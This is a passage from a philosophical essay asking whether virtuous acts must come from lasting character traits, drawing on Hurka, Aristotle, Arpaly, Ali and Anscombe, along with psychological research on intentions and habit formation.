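Hurka also holds that an attitude always has less value than its object. Suppose that the sick woman's pain has a value of −100 and that full compassion for it is worth a tenth as much, or +10. (The fraction is only for illustration. Hurka's principle requires it to be less than one.)

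- If the woman suffers and Ines feels full compassion, the total is −90.
- If she suffers and an onlooker feels nothing, the total is −100, and lower still once we count the onlooker's callousness as an evil.
- If Victor gets +5 of pleasure from her fear, and the malice in it is worth −10, his enjoyment adds −5 and the total is −105. Hurka accepts that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure, but thinks the malice usually outweighs it.
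- If nobody falls ill and nobody feels anything, the total is 0.

Compassion improves a bad situation but does not make it good. If it were worth +120, the illness and the compassion together would come to +20, and it would be better for the woman to fall ill beside a sympathetic neighbour than to stay well. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to think that virtue is the lesser good. However, the principle limits only the value of each attitude, so if we simply add the values, eleven compassionate neighbours would still outweigh the pain. Someone who accepts these numbers must either limit the total as well or give up simple addition.

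The theory helps to explain why a person's record might not matter. The value of Ines's concern depends on what it is directed at, whether it is for or against that object, and how strong it is, but not on her past. But the theory is also compatible with the dispositional view, since one could add that fitting attitudes are virtuous only when they come from a lasting trait. Hurka set the dispute about traits aside when he used the theory to explain the link between virtue and right action. The theory gives the act-based view a rationale, but the same-motive comparison is still the main argument against Aristotle.

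The theory also relies on intuitions about what is good in itself. Wiegman and Dale (2024), in *The co-evolution of virtue and desert*, try to debunk such intuitions by explaining how they evolved. If people would find compassion good in itself whether or not it was, their intuition is weak evidence that it is. Such an argument would threaten Aristotelian theories as well as Hurka's, because both hold that virtue is good in itself.

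### What is left for traits

Hurka thinks traits matter a great deal in practice because they produce virtuous acts and feelings, which in turn benefit other people. Traits may be the most reliable source of such acts, and if so, he thinks developing good ones should be the central aim of moral education. A parent who accepted the act-based view could therefore raise a child much as an Aristotelian would.

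Traits can also have some value in themselves. Hurka cites Ross for this, but Ross went further than Hurka's summary suggests, saying that a brave man's courage is morally good "when it is dormant no less than when it is being exercised". Ross may mean only that dormant courage is as truly good as exercised courage, not that it is good to the same degree. The claim that a trait typically has less value than the acts and feelings it produces is Hurka's own.

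Many modern followers of Aristotle take the other extreme, claiming that the virtues are the traits a person needs to flourish. Hurka points out that, taken literally, this makes a person's virtuous acts mere side effects of what is valuable. Aristotle avoided the problem by holding that flourishing consists mainly in exercising the virtues. He and Hurka therefore agree that active virtue matters more than dormant virtue, but disagree about whether an act must come from a trait to count as active virtue.

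They also disagree about how great a good virtue is. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), Aristotle valued the virtues because they exercise human reason and so realise a central part of human nature. His modern followers call virtue a great moral good, which contributes to a person's welfare but is more than that. They also think its value is different in kind from that of a state of affairs such as someone being free from pain, and in some sense greater. Hurka considers these claims indefensible, but Cokelet argues in *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* that at least one Aristotelian version of them survives Hurka's criticisms.

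If Cokelet is right, the sums above are misleading, because compassion and pain would not belong on a single scale. Still, the fact that it is almost never right to choose to act less virtuously than one could does not show that virtue outranks everything else. Hurka explains that fact without ranking virtue so high. Suppose I can produce a good worth 10 or another worth 6, and wanting each adds a tenth of its value. The totals are 11 and 6.6. Producing the first good was already the right choice, and counting my motive only widens the gap from 4 to 4.4.

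Cokelet's conclusion would not settle whether acts or traits come first. Ross believed that virtue is more valuable than any amount of pleasure or knowledge, and he still began with motives. Someone could hold that Ines's one act of kindness was a very great good.

### Act First Responsibilism

Philosophers have a similar dispute about intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and thoroughness. "Responsibilists" understand these as traits of people who care about truth, and most of them hold that an act is intellectually virtuous only if it comes from such a trait. Mueller (2025) reverses this order in *Rethinking Epistemic Responsibilist Virtue* and calls the view "Act First Responsibilism".

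Mueller imagines a friend who hears a speaker argue for cutting welfare programmes. The friend dislikes the idea but asks the speaker to explain it because she wants to understand the reasoning. This is an open-minded act even if she is not an open-minded person. If she had listened only because she was afraid to interrupt, her act would not have been virtuous. In general, Mueller says, an act is intellectually virtuous if the person is motivated primarily by a concern for truth and this concern leads her to act as the virtue requires.

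Mueller then defines the trait in terms of the acts. A person is open-minded if she performs open-minded acts, from that motive, in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. She has the virtue more fully the more reliably she acts this way and the more kinds of situation this covers. The trait can also be narrow, as when a scholar is conscientious about Camus but careless about Foucault. Because the definition includes possible situations, a person can have a trait she has had no chance to use. Under a moral version of the definition, Owen could count as kind, provided that he would have helped people if he had met any.

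Mueller divides such a trait into two dispositions, one to care about truth and one to act open-mindedly. When something brings out the first, the person wants to understand, and this desire triggers the second, so she listens. A person could have both dispositions without this connection, for instance if he loves truth but listens to opponents only out of politeness. A person acquires the virtue largely by strengthening the connection through practice, until the desire reliably leads to the act.

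A single act can be virtuous without either disposition, and Mueller thinks it is then worth just as much. She supports this with an analogy from Duncan Pritchard. If two cups of coffee are equally good, nobody cares which came from a reliable machine. We value the machine because we value good coffee. Defenders of the dispositional view will object that we often admire a person through her acts but do not admire a machine through its coffee. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't by itself show that an act is better when it comes from a disposition.

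Much of this also applies to moral virtue. We can replace the concern for truth with concern for other people, and say that kindness links a disposition to feel this concern with a disposition to help. Here too, a person can have one disposition without the other. A shy man may often feel for people in trouble and do nothing, while a well-drilled receptionist may help everyone and care about none of them. If kindness comes in degrees, Ines would be a very slightly kind person, which seems better than having to say either that she is kind or that her kindness that night was not real.

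Moral motives, however, are more varied than intellectual ones. Mueller can trace every intellectual virtue to a concern for truth, but Ross needed three good motives. A moral version of Mueller's account would have to specify which motive should be primary when they conflict, as duty and affection can. It would also have to explain malice, because the dog-kicker wants the dog to suffer, whereas someone who believes carelessly usually just cares too little about the truth.

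Critics also object that a narrow trait, a virtue confined to one area of life, deserves little praise. Abrol Fairweather gives the example of a person who is honest at work but not with friends, family or the public. Mueller replies that we admire a physicist's thoroughness in her experiments even if she is thorough about nothing else. This reply is convincing for thoroughness, but less so for honesty. If a man lies freely to his wife, we wonder whether he tells his colleagues the truth because he cares about honesty or because he might get caught lying. Hurka could reply that the lies at home are only evidence about the man's motive at work. But then we sometimes have to know how a person behaves elsewhere to say what their motive was.

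## Whether a motive can be identified without reference to character

Having a motive may partly consist in what a person would do in other circumstances. If so, the lies a man tells his wife may be more than evidence about why he is honest at work. It would also mean that nobody could tell why Ines drove her neighbour to hospital just from what went through her mind that night, and it would be harder to say that she and Ruth had the same motive.

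### Acting for a reason

People can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A man may want exercise and know that walking to work would give him some, yet walk only because his car won't start. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a reason for acting consists of a desire and a belief that the act will help to satisfy it, and that someone acts for that reason if the desire and belief cause the act. On this account, the man's wish for exercise was not his reason for walking, because it did not cause him to walk.

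This account seems to suit the act-based view. To find the motive, we look for the desire that caused the act, and we can apparently ignore what the person is usually like.

Davidson noticed a gap in his own causal account of acting for a reason. In a 1973 paper he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he did not let go for that reason, because he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this deviant causation. A desire must cause an act in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying in general what the right way is.

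### The joke-teller, Caligula and Huckleberry Finn

Ali (2020), in *Manifestations of Virtue*, argues that the act-based view faces this problem and others like it. His opponents, including Hurka and Crisp, think that a right act deserves full praise if the right occurrent attitude motivated it. Ali takes an occurrent attitude to be one that we could attribute to someone without assuming anything about their dispositions. This is stricter than "present at the moment", and much of his argument depends on it. His model is a desire that figures in deliberation. The person recognises, though not always consciously, that they have the desire, and they choose the act because it seems likely to satisfy that desire.

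Suppose that people deserve praise for telling jokes when they want to make others laugh. Alp wants to make you laugh, notices how badly he wants to impress you, and becomes nervous. He blurts out a joke that he thinks is worthless and has resolved never to repeat. If you asked why he told it, he might say that he wanted to make you laugh. But his desire led to the joke by making him nervous, as the climber's desire did, and he told it more or less by accident.

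Caligula, by contrast, is calm. He tells someone a joke because he wants to make her laugh, and he wants this because he knows laughing will cause her tremendous pain. The supposedly good desire to make her laugh figures in his deliberation only as a means to a cruel end.

The obvious remedy is to require that the person want the good thing for its own sake. Ali replies that that desire would then have to appear in the person's deliberation, and that in some praiseworthy acts, such as Huckleberry Finn's, it does not.

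In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When the opportunity comes he can't, and he concludes that he is weak-willed and may as well remain a bad boy. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that during their time on the raft, Huck keeps noticing, without ever reflecting on it, that Jim is a person much like himself. He even apologises to Jim, which his society would have considered unthinkable. On Arpaly's reading, Huck can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person. Jim's being a person is also what makes helping him right, so Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise even though he believes he is doing wrong.

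If she is correct, the concern for which Huck deserves credit plays no part in his deliberation. He would not even say that Jim is a person, let alone that respect for Jim justifies helping him.

These examples refute the model, but it is not clear that Hurka held it. He requires a desire for another person's good for its own sake, which Caligula lacks. The act-based view also doesn't require people to know what they want. Hurka could say that Huck's concern for Jim was present and active when Huck hesitated, whether or not Huck could have named it. But Hurka would still have to explain what makes it true that Huck acted from concern for Jim rather than from squeamishness.

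### The self-deceived giver

One suggestion is that a person's motive is whatever consideration he takes himself to be acting on. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whom Ali quotes, points out that we usually know our reasons without having to work them out. A man walking to the shops to buy a hammer does not need to ask himself why he is going. This works for Caligula, who knows that he is telling the joke to cause pain, but less well for Huck, who misunderstands himself.

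Ali's objection concerns a selfish woman who gives to charity only because it happens to serve her interests. She badly wants to be a charitable person and has convinced herself that she is acting from moral concern. She need not have meant to deceive herself, since wishful thinking can produce the same belief. She sincerely believes that her motive is good, but she deserves no credit for giving.

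So her motive must be what actually explains her giving, whatever she thinks her motive is. To find it, we have to look at her from the outside and consider wants and feelings she may not know she has. Ali argues that explanations of this kind always involve dispositions. When we say that self-interest moved her, we imply that she would not have given if giving had not served her interests. Likewise, Caligula is disposed to tell the joke when it will hurt, whereas someone with a good motive would be disposed to tell it when it will amuse. Ali concludes that a good motive is already a disposition of some kind, so his opponents cannot contrast motives with dispositions.

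This seems largely right, but the dispositions may be very brief. A hot iron is disposed to scorch cloth, and it loses this disposition within minutes of being unplugged. Ines, too, may have been disposed for just one evening to help the woman even if doing so left her somewhat worse off. That would be enough to distinguish her from the self-deceived giver. None of Ali's examples requires the firm and unchangeable character that Aristotle demanded.

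A lasting trait does not solve the problem of deviant causation either. A kind nurse might worry so much about a patient that her hands shake and she knocks over a glass, which turns out to have contained the wrong medicine. Her kindness caused her to help the patient, but she did not knock over the glass out of kindness. Aristotle's followers also need to explain how a trait must lead to an act for the act to be done from that trait, and they cannot do so simply by pointing out that the trait is stable.

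### Does the disposition matter because it resembles virtue?

Ali argues that good motives are dispositions, but he makes only a modest claim about virtue. He allows that Ronnie, Crisp's gangster, may deserve full praise for his one kind act. But he thinks we have to mention virtue to explain why Ronnie deserves it.

Ronnie's disposition falls short of virtue because it is weaker, narrower or briefer, but many other dispositions also fall short and earn no credit. One might say that Ronnie's matters because it responds to the facts that make helping right. Ali answers that a virtuous person responds to the same facts more fully, so we would still have to explain why Ronnie's lesser response is enough. He proposes that the disposition matters because it resembles virtue. For example, someone may have a virtuous person's disposition only for a moment, be about to acquire it permanently, or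 have mastered part of it. Ali suggests that Hurka's soldier had short-lived virtue, while Ronnie may be at an early stage of developing it.

This description of Ronnie is not very plausible. Crisp suggests that Ronnie may have felt sorry for the woman because her perfume reminded him of a past girlfriend, and nothing indicates that he is about to reform. It is more plausible that he was briefly virtuous. But that means only that he was disposed for a moment as a virtuous person would be, and Hurka could accept most of this.

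A more serious problem is that almost anyone who does right resembles a virtuous person in some way. The self-deceived giver donates what a generous woman would donate and sincerely gives the same reasons. To exclude her, Ali would have to require that a giver resemble the generous woman in her concern for other people. But then the concern itself seems to deserve the credit, and the comparison with a virtuous person looks unnecessary.

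Ali also argues that moral theories tell us what virtue is but do not describe the lesser disposition. For example, if utilitarianism is true, virtue is the disposition to maximise utility. But this explains virtue in terms of utility, and a utilitarian could explain the value of lesser dispositions in the same way.

Ali's charge of arbitrariness works best against Crisp, who speaks of "full" praise and so needs to say where it begins. The charge has less force if credit comes in degrees, because a stronger concern can then earn more credit and nobody has to pick out one disposition as the right one. Ali makes a good case that motives involve dispositions, but a much weaker case that these dispositions matter because they resemble virtue.

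### The dog-lover

If a motive depends partly on what a person would have done in other circumstances, we need to know which circumstances count. Arpaly and Julia Markovits disagree about this, though they agree about a great deal else. Tal and Tierney place both among those who think an act has moral worth when the person does it because of the features that make it right. The rival camp thinks the person must do it because it is right.

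Arpaly adds that the stronger the concern behind an act, the more praise the person deserves. One sign of strong concern is that it would take a lot to stop the person from acting. Arpaly describes three people who give to others. The first would do so even during a severe depression. The second does so as long as she has no serious problems on her mind. The third gives on a Sunday morning because a charity telephones and her credit card is close to the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but Arpaly thinks the first deserves the most praise and the third very little.

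In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save a group of strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. Markovits thinks it would be ungenerous to praise him less for this, since the dog was not there. He may care too much about the dog and still care enough about the strangers, for whom he was willing to die.

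The dog's absence is the weaker part of this argument. The second of Arpaly's givers was not depressed when she gave, and the third did not have to get up to find her card. If we could ignore every obstacle that did not arise, all three would deserve the same praise. It is hard to believe that the woman in bed deserves as much as the others.

The point about excessive concern for the dog is better. Suppose we could measure how much people care about things. The dog-lover's concern for the strangers is 90, his attachment to his own life is 80, and his attachment to the dog is 100. A fair-weather giver's concern for others is 15, which is enough to overcome tonight's obstacles, at 5, but not a depression, at 50. Both would fail to help in some circumstances, the dog-lover because he is extraordinarily attached to the dog, and the giver because she does not care very much about others.

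Arpaly could accept this. She wrote before Markovits and does not discuss the dog-lover, but she says that resistance to obstacles indicates strong concern only when other things are equal. The two would still disagree in principle if Markovits holds that what people would have done in other circumstances never matters, because Arpaly treats it as evidence of how much they cared.

What a desire would overcome may be more than evidence of its strength. Part of what makes the strength of the dog-lover's concern 90 and not 15 is that it would outweigh a good deal, including his fear of death. Hurka also measures a desire's goodness partly by its strength, so he too seems to need facts about what the desire would overcome.

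Like Hurka, Arpaly separates the depth of a concern from how long it has lasted, so none of this makes the past important. A teacher who comes to care deeply about his students after reading a novel may, within a few months, be as devoted as a colleague who has not missed a class in twenty-six years.

She contrasts Huck with Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries mention attacks of compassion for the Nazis' victims, which he regarded as weakness and easily overcame. She imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, he deserves almost no praise, since he gave in to compassion only because he was tired. Ines's concern might have been as deep as the converted teacher's or as shallow as Goebbels's. Her years of indifference make us suspect that it was shallow, but they do not prove it.

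### A father at a soccer game

In *Dispositional Character, and the Value of Acts*, Cokelet tries to answer Hurka's same-motive comparison, at least for acts among people who are close.

Randy goes to his son's soccer game because he wants to support him, and he feels love and pride as he watches. But he does not usually value his son or their relationship very much. If his friends had invited him to a bar, he would have gone there without regret. Cokelet thinks Randy's attendance is less good and less praiseworthy than it would be if he were a better father, because it "means less". We care how much our parents and friends value us, and we learn this partly from what they do. Randy's son might be only mildly pleased, expecting his father to be back to normal tomorrow.

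Cokelet distinguishes what people value at a given time from what they value over the years. Even brief valuing involves dispositions. It would be very odd for Jane to tell Dan that she values his friendship above her career but would happily betray him to get ahead. Randy may truly value his son for one afternoon, with all the dispositions this involves, but Cokelet still thinks Randy's coming would be worth more if he had valued his son all along.

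Ali objects that this applies only to acts whose value lies in what they communicate. A father's coming to the game is valuable because it conveys his support, and it cannot convey support that he does not have. Repeating one's wedding vows is likewise empty without the devotion they express. Saving a stranger's life does not have to convey anything about the rescuer, so Ali thinks Cokelet has found no general connection between virtue and praise.

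Cokelet does offer an example involving strangers. A member of a religious cult dislikes having money and gives $20 to a homeless person. Cokelet claims that even if she wants to help, her gift is less generous than it would be if she valued the money. Ali replies that her motive at the time can explain this, because she does not see herself as giving up something valuable.

Ali is right that Randy's case does not generalise, and Cokelet himself grants for the sake of argument that character made no difference to Ronnie's rescue. But Ali goes too far in suggesting that Randy's act would have no value without a good character behind it. An afternoon of real support is surely worth something to the boy. The boy may also be disappointed in his father rather than in what his father did that afternoon. Still, people do much of the good they do for family and friends, so even a claim limited to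 close relationships would matter.

### Values that need not last

Luvisotto and Roessler defend a more general connection between acts and character, which they understand more loosely as what a person values. They hold that an act is generous only if the person values generosity to some degree, however recent or fragile that value is. They take this view of character from the sixteenth-century essayist Michel de Montaigne, who observed that a man may charge bravely into battle and later torment himself over a lost lawsuit.

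Luvisotto and Roessler consider Hurka's example of a man who kicks a dog. Suppose we know the man and believe he is not at all vicious. On Hurka's view, this should not affect our judgement of the kick. Luvisotto and Roessler think we would be puzzled, and would wonder whether he felt threatened by the dog, whether he was in a normal state of mind, and whether we knew him as well as we thought. Hurka could answer that we ask these questions only to find out what the man's motive was. Luvisotto and Roessler therefore need to show that character helps make sense of motives as well as providing evidence about them.

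The argument relies on a puzzle from Thomas Nagel. Someone accepts a job offer, and we explain her decision by the reasons in favour, such as a higher salary. If she had refused, we would have explained her refusal by the reasons against, such as a heavier teaching load. Since either explanation would have been equally good, neither seems to explain why she accepted instead of refusing.

Luvisotto and Roessler adopt a solution from the philosopher Fred Schueler. If the woman is slightly avaricious, the salary counts for more with her, and nobody who knows her will be surprised that she took the job. We understand her motive better by knowing what sort of person she is. They use the same point to answer the comparison with baking. An act, unlike a cake, is good because of its motive, and we may not understand the motive without knowing something about the person's values.

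The solution works well for the job offer, where the reasons are finely balanced and we know something else about the woman. Luvisotto and Roessler leave open whether it applies to all actions, and it is less helpful with Ines. We would like to know why the woman's distress moved Ines that night after so many years of indifference, but saying that she had a kind streak explains little if our only evidence is that she drove to the hospital. We would learn more by hearing that her own mother had died there a month before. Luvisotto and Roessler could say that the death had changed her values, though this would be plausible only if it had affected what she did on more than one evening.

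Even if values can be so short-lived, Luvisotto and Roessler's requirement may exclude some motives that Hurka would not, namely those that are foreign to the person. Suppose a medicine gives a gentle man a real desire to hurt a dog, and the desire lasts one minute. He kicks the dog and is horrified afterwards. Hurka would apparently have to call the kick vicious, because it came from malice. Luvisotto and Roessler could say that the malice had no basis in the man's values. Many people would agree, though perhaps only because they think the man is not to blame.

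### What remains of the disagreement

Defenders of the act-based view cannot plausibly treat a motive as a passing mental state with no implications for what the person would have done in other circumstances. But they can accept that a motive has such implications and still keep most of their view. Mueller, for example, already allows a good motive to be a cluster of mental states instead of a single one. When she says that an act can be virtuous without a virtuous disposition, she need only mean without a lasting one.

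Defenders of the dispositional view have to give up more, because neither Ali's argument nor Luvisotto and Roessler's supports Aristotle's requirement of a firm and unchangeable character. On both arguments, Ines may have acted just as well as Ruth if she was really concerned for the woman. Ali and Hurka could agree about every such case and still disagree about why concern for others is good. Ali would say it is good because it resembles virtue, and Hurka because the woman's pain is bad.

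Cokelet's disagreement with Hurka also affects particular judgements. If the sick woman had been Ines's sister, Cokelet could say that Ines's years of indifference made the drive to hospital less good than the same drive by a devoted sister. Hurka would have to say that the drive was just as good if the concern behind it was the same, even if it meant less to the sick sister.

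## How intentions and habits produce conduct

Caring about someone does not guarantee helping them. Ines might have felt just as sorry for her neighbour and decided to drive her to hospital, but then dithered until somebody else did it. People with a good motive usually judge that something is worth doing and form an intention to do it before they act, and they can fail at either step. Someone who helps out of habit may skip both steps. She may not have a kind thought at the time either, which is awkward for a theory that goodness lies in present motives.

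### The question "Why?"

People speak of intention in three ways. A man can intend to visit a friend next month, put on his coat with the intention of visiting her now, or offend her intentionally when he gets there. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what these have in common. In *Intention* (1957), she defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. She admitted that this sense is hard to define without going in a circle. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" also answers a "Why?" question, but it gives only a cause of the accident.

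*An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action* (Kalis and Ometto, 2019) explains when it makes sense to ask someone why she is doing something. Suppose a woman leans against a doorbell without realising it. If you ask why she is ringing, she can only say that she didn't know she was. The question still doesn't apply if she works out that she is ringing by noticing where her elbow is. Someone who rings on purpose has what Anscombe called practical knowledge. She knows that she is ringing without observing herself, and she usually knows what she is doing it for. Similarly, a cook can say that he is reaching for an onion because he is chopping onions, chopping them because he is making risotto, and making risotto because he is preparing Christmas dinner.

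Davidson looked for a desire and a belief that caused the act. Richter's *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)* explains that for Anscombe, the intention is an aspect of the act, not an earlier event that causes it. This could help the act-based view. On Anscombe's account, Ines's motive need not be an event that came before she picked up the car keys, so she could have had a good motive without stopping to think.

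Kalis and Ometto say that Anscombe's account leaves no room for people to be wrong about the means and ends of their own actions. Ali's self-deceived giver seems to be wrong about her end, because she thinks she gives to help others when she really gives to benefit herself. A follower of Anscombe could answer that self-interest explains her giving without being her end. If so, knowing a person's end does not always tell us whether she deserves credit.

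People can also do something intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of a man who earns his wages by pumping water into a house and carries on after he learns that the water contains poison. He doesn't want to harm anyone, but he poisons the inhabitants intentionally. Ross's treatment of the official who favours his friend fits this case too. The man's wish to earn a living is harmless in itself, and his act is bad because the thought of the people in the house did not stop him.

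### Intentions as plans

The question "Why?" suits an action under way better than a future one. A reviewer can intend to write about a book she has not yet opened. Some of Anscombe's followers say that she is already on the way to writing, if only barely. But it is hard to believe that someone who plans to blink at three o'clock tomorrow is already on the way to blinking, since he has nothing to do until then.

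The American philosopher Michael Bratman made such plans the centre of his theory in 1987. He argued that an intention is a separate state of mind from even the strongest desire, because it commits the person to acting. Suppose that on Friday Ruth decides to drive her neighbour to a clinic on Tuesday. Unless something changes, she won't reconsider the decision every morning. She will work out how to carry it out, such as by filling the car with petrol, and she will turn down a lunch that would clash with it. Bratman thinks we need intentions of this kind because we can't always deliberate well when it is time to act, and because other people and our later selves have to be able to rely on us.

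Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that the act is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options even when they know that neither is better. If two hospitals are equally good, Ines has to choose one without judging it to be the best. Deciding is therefore a further step after judging. Bratman also held that deciding to do something does not create a new reason to do it, because otherwise people could justify a foolish decision simply by making it.

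Plans are hard to place on either side of the dispute about character. Ruth still intends to drive to the clinic while she is asleep on Monday night, so her intention is more than a passing thought or feeling. But it will be gone by Wednesday, so it is hardly a trait. An act-based view can treat it as a short-lived disposition, which motives seem to involve anyway. Plans also carry a moral risk, because someone who has stopped reconsidering may not notice that the neighbour she meant to drive no longer wants to go.

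### Weakness of will

People sometimes judge that one thing would be better, all things considered, and freely do another. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia. Socrates and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare both denied that it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Hare's argument. Hare thought that moral judgements exist to guide conduct. On his view, to judge "I ought to visit my aunt" is to accept the command "Let me visit my aunt", and a person who sincerely accepts a command to himself obeys it if he can. A man who stays at home therefore either could not go or did not really think he ought to. In the second case, he may have meant only that most people would say he ought to.

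Both kinds of case occur, but some cases seem to fit neither. J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice-cream bombe that the college kitchen had divided into one portion per diner. He did not lose control of himself or snatch at the dish, and he wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse".

Davidson accepted that weakness of will happens and tried to explain how it could. He found it plausible that people choosing between two actions want more to do the one they judge better, and that if they intentionally do either, they do the one they want more. Together these principles seem to rule out weakness of will. Davidson's solution was that a smoker may judge that quitting is better in light of all the reasons she has considered, and also judge, without that qualification, that smoking is better. The second judgement is her intention, and she acts on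 it. Few philosophers have found this convincing, because a smoker can apparently judge without qualification that she should quit, and still smoke.

If Bratman is right that deciding is separate from judging what to do, a person can fail at either step. A smoker might judge that she should quit but never decide to, or she might decide to quit and give in the next day. Richard Holton reserves the term "weakness of will" for failures like the second, in which someone gives up a resolution too easily.

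Huckleberry Finn judged that he ought to turn Jim in, decided to do it, and then didn't. If Arpaly is right about why, his failure is to his credit, so weakness of will is not always a moral fault. Whether it is a fault depends on whether the person's judgement was better than the motive that overrode it. More often, a man knows he should visit his aunt but watches television instead. His wish to see her is good, but Hurka judges concerns by comparing their strength with the importance of their objects, and a wish weaker than the desire to watch television is probably too weak to be much of a virtue.

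### How much a change of intention changes

To measure how closely actions follow intentions, Conner and Norman (2025) combined six meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*. Across 465 studies, the correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.42, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. But people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise, and in the studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. A correlation also doesn't measure how much behaviour would change if intentions did (*The Intention-Behavior Gap*).

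Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) reviews 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group, then compared what the two groups did. Psychologists express the difference as d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 puts the average treated person ahead of about 64 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect.

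Later reviews cover fewer experiments, and their results vary more. Conner and Norman report that Rhodes and Dickau (2012), with 11 experiments on physical activity, found effects of 0.45 on intentions and only 0.15 on behaviour. McDermott and colleagues (2016), with 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, found effects of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour.

Intentions seem to affect behaviour, because experiments that changed intentions more also changed behaviour more. But intentions explain only part of the 0.36 change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran examined 15 further experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. The gap between intention and behaviour may also look wider than it is. Webb and Sheeran counted only experiments in which intentions changed significantly, which favours those that overestimated the change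 by chance. O'Keefe (2021), cited by Conner and Norman, reviewed 317 studies and found that persuasive messages affected intentions and behaviour by similar amounts.

Much of this research concerns health and may not apply to acts such as visiting a lonely neighbour, but some of the findings bear on how we judge people who don't do what they meant to. In one study, intentions that stayed the same over time correlated with behaviour at 0.60, and intentions that wavered at 0.27. A person whose good intentions come to nothing may therefore never have settled on them. But intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder for them to reach. A woman with no car may intend to visit her sick friend as firmly as Ruth would and get there less often. Hume thought we should judge her by what she wanted to do, and here he seems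 right.

### If-then plans

One way to narrow the gap between intention and action is to decide in advance when and where to act. Someone who intends to be a better neighbour might plan, "If the curtains next door are still closed at ten, I will knock." Psychologists call this kind of plan, which links a situation to a response, an implementation intention. Gollwitzer and Sheeran, in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), found that such plans had an average effect size of 0.65 on reaching goals across 94 tests.

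The newest meta-analysis, which Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer published in 2024, covers 642 tests and gives a lower figure. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions* reports its average effect as 0.36 across all outcomes, including thoughts and feelings, and 0.27 for behaviour. Studies that find nothing often go unpublished, which inflates averages. One correction for this left the overall figure almost unchanged at 0.35, but another reduced it to 0.15. So making a plan probably helps, though less than the first review suggested. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated, rehearsed them, and put them in if-then form.

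These plans also separate the choice from the act. Someone who knocks at ten because he sees the closed curtains may not deliberate at that moment, since he made his choice the night before, out of concern for the old man. Whether that concern still motivates him at ten is much the same question that habits raise.

### How a habit works

Psychologists usually define a habit as a learned response that a familiar cue sets off automatically. Kalis and Ometto describe a woman who runs every morning at nine. At first she has to decide to go. After enough repetitions in the same setting, seeing the clock is enough to make her reach for her running shoes without deliberation or effort. She may do so even the day after badly injuring her knee, because a habit does not adjust at once when a person's goals change. Kalis and Ometto also retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret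 mission and, out of habit, marched off in perfect formation.

Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, studied how long habits take to form. They asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do once a day after the same cue, such as breakfast, for twelve weeks. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the behaviour felt. Typically the ratings rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Among the 39 people whose ratings fitted this curve well, the median time to come within 5 percent of the plateau was 66 days, and individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest times are projections, since the study lasted only 84 days. Missing a single day made little difference.

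Singh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits in *Time to Form a Habit* and found a similar spread. In the studies that measured how long habits took to form, medians ranged from 59 to 66 days and averages from 106 to 154 days, with individuals taking anywhere from 4 to 335 days, so there is no standard period. We also can't use these figures to estimate how long it takes to become kind, because helping people requires different acts on different days, unlike a habit such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast.

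Habits also help explain the gap between intention and behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions had less effect on things they did often in stable settings, where habit could take over. For example, a man may sincerely resolve to listen to his wife but keep interrupting her at dinner out of habit.

### Whether a habitual kind act is chosen

Suppose Ruth phones an elderly widower, Mr Lewis, every Sunday at six. She began because she thought he must be lonely. Years later, she hears the clock strike and dials while wondering what to cook. She doesn't consider whether to ring, and she feels nothing in particular for Mr Lewis until he answers.

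If choice requires deliberation, as Aristotle's definition suggests, Ruth did not choose to ring Mr Lewis. John Cooper reads Aristotle more generously, as requiring only that a person have reasons which would amount to a deliberation if she spelled them out. This reading would also explain how Aristotle's soldier can act bravely in an ambush. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, distinguishes chosen acts, which result from thinking about what to do, from deliberated acts, which result from thinking about what one ought to do. An act can be intentional without being either. On this account, Ruth's call is intentional but unchosen. If Mr Lewis had been rude the week before, she might have hesitated and then thought "I always ring on Sundays". Her call would then have been chosen, though still not deliberated.

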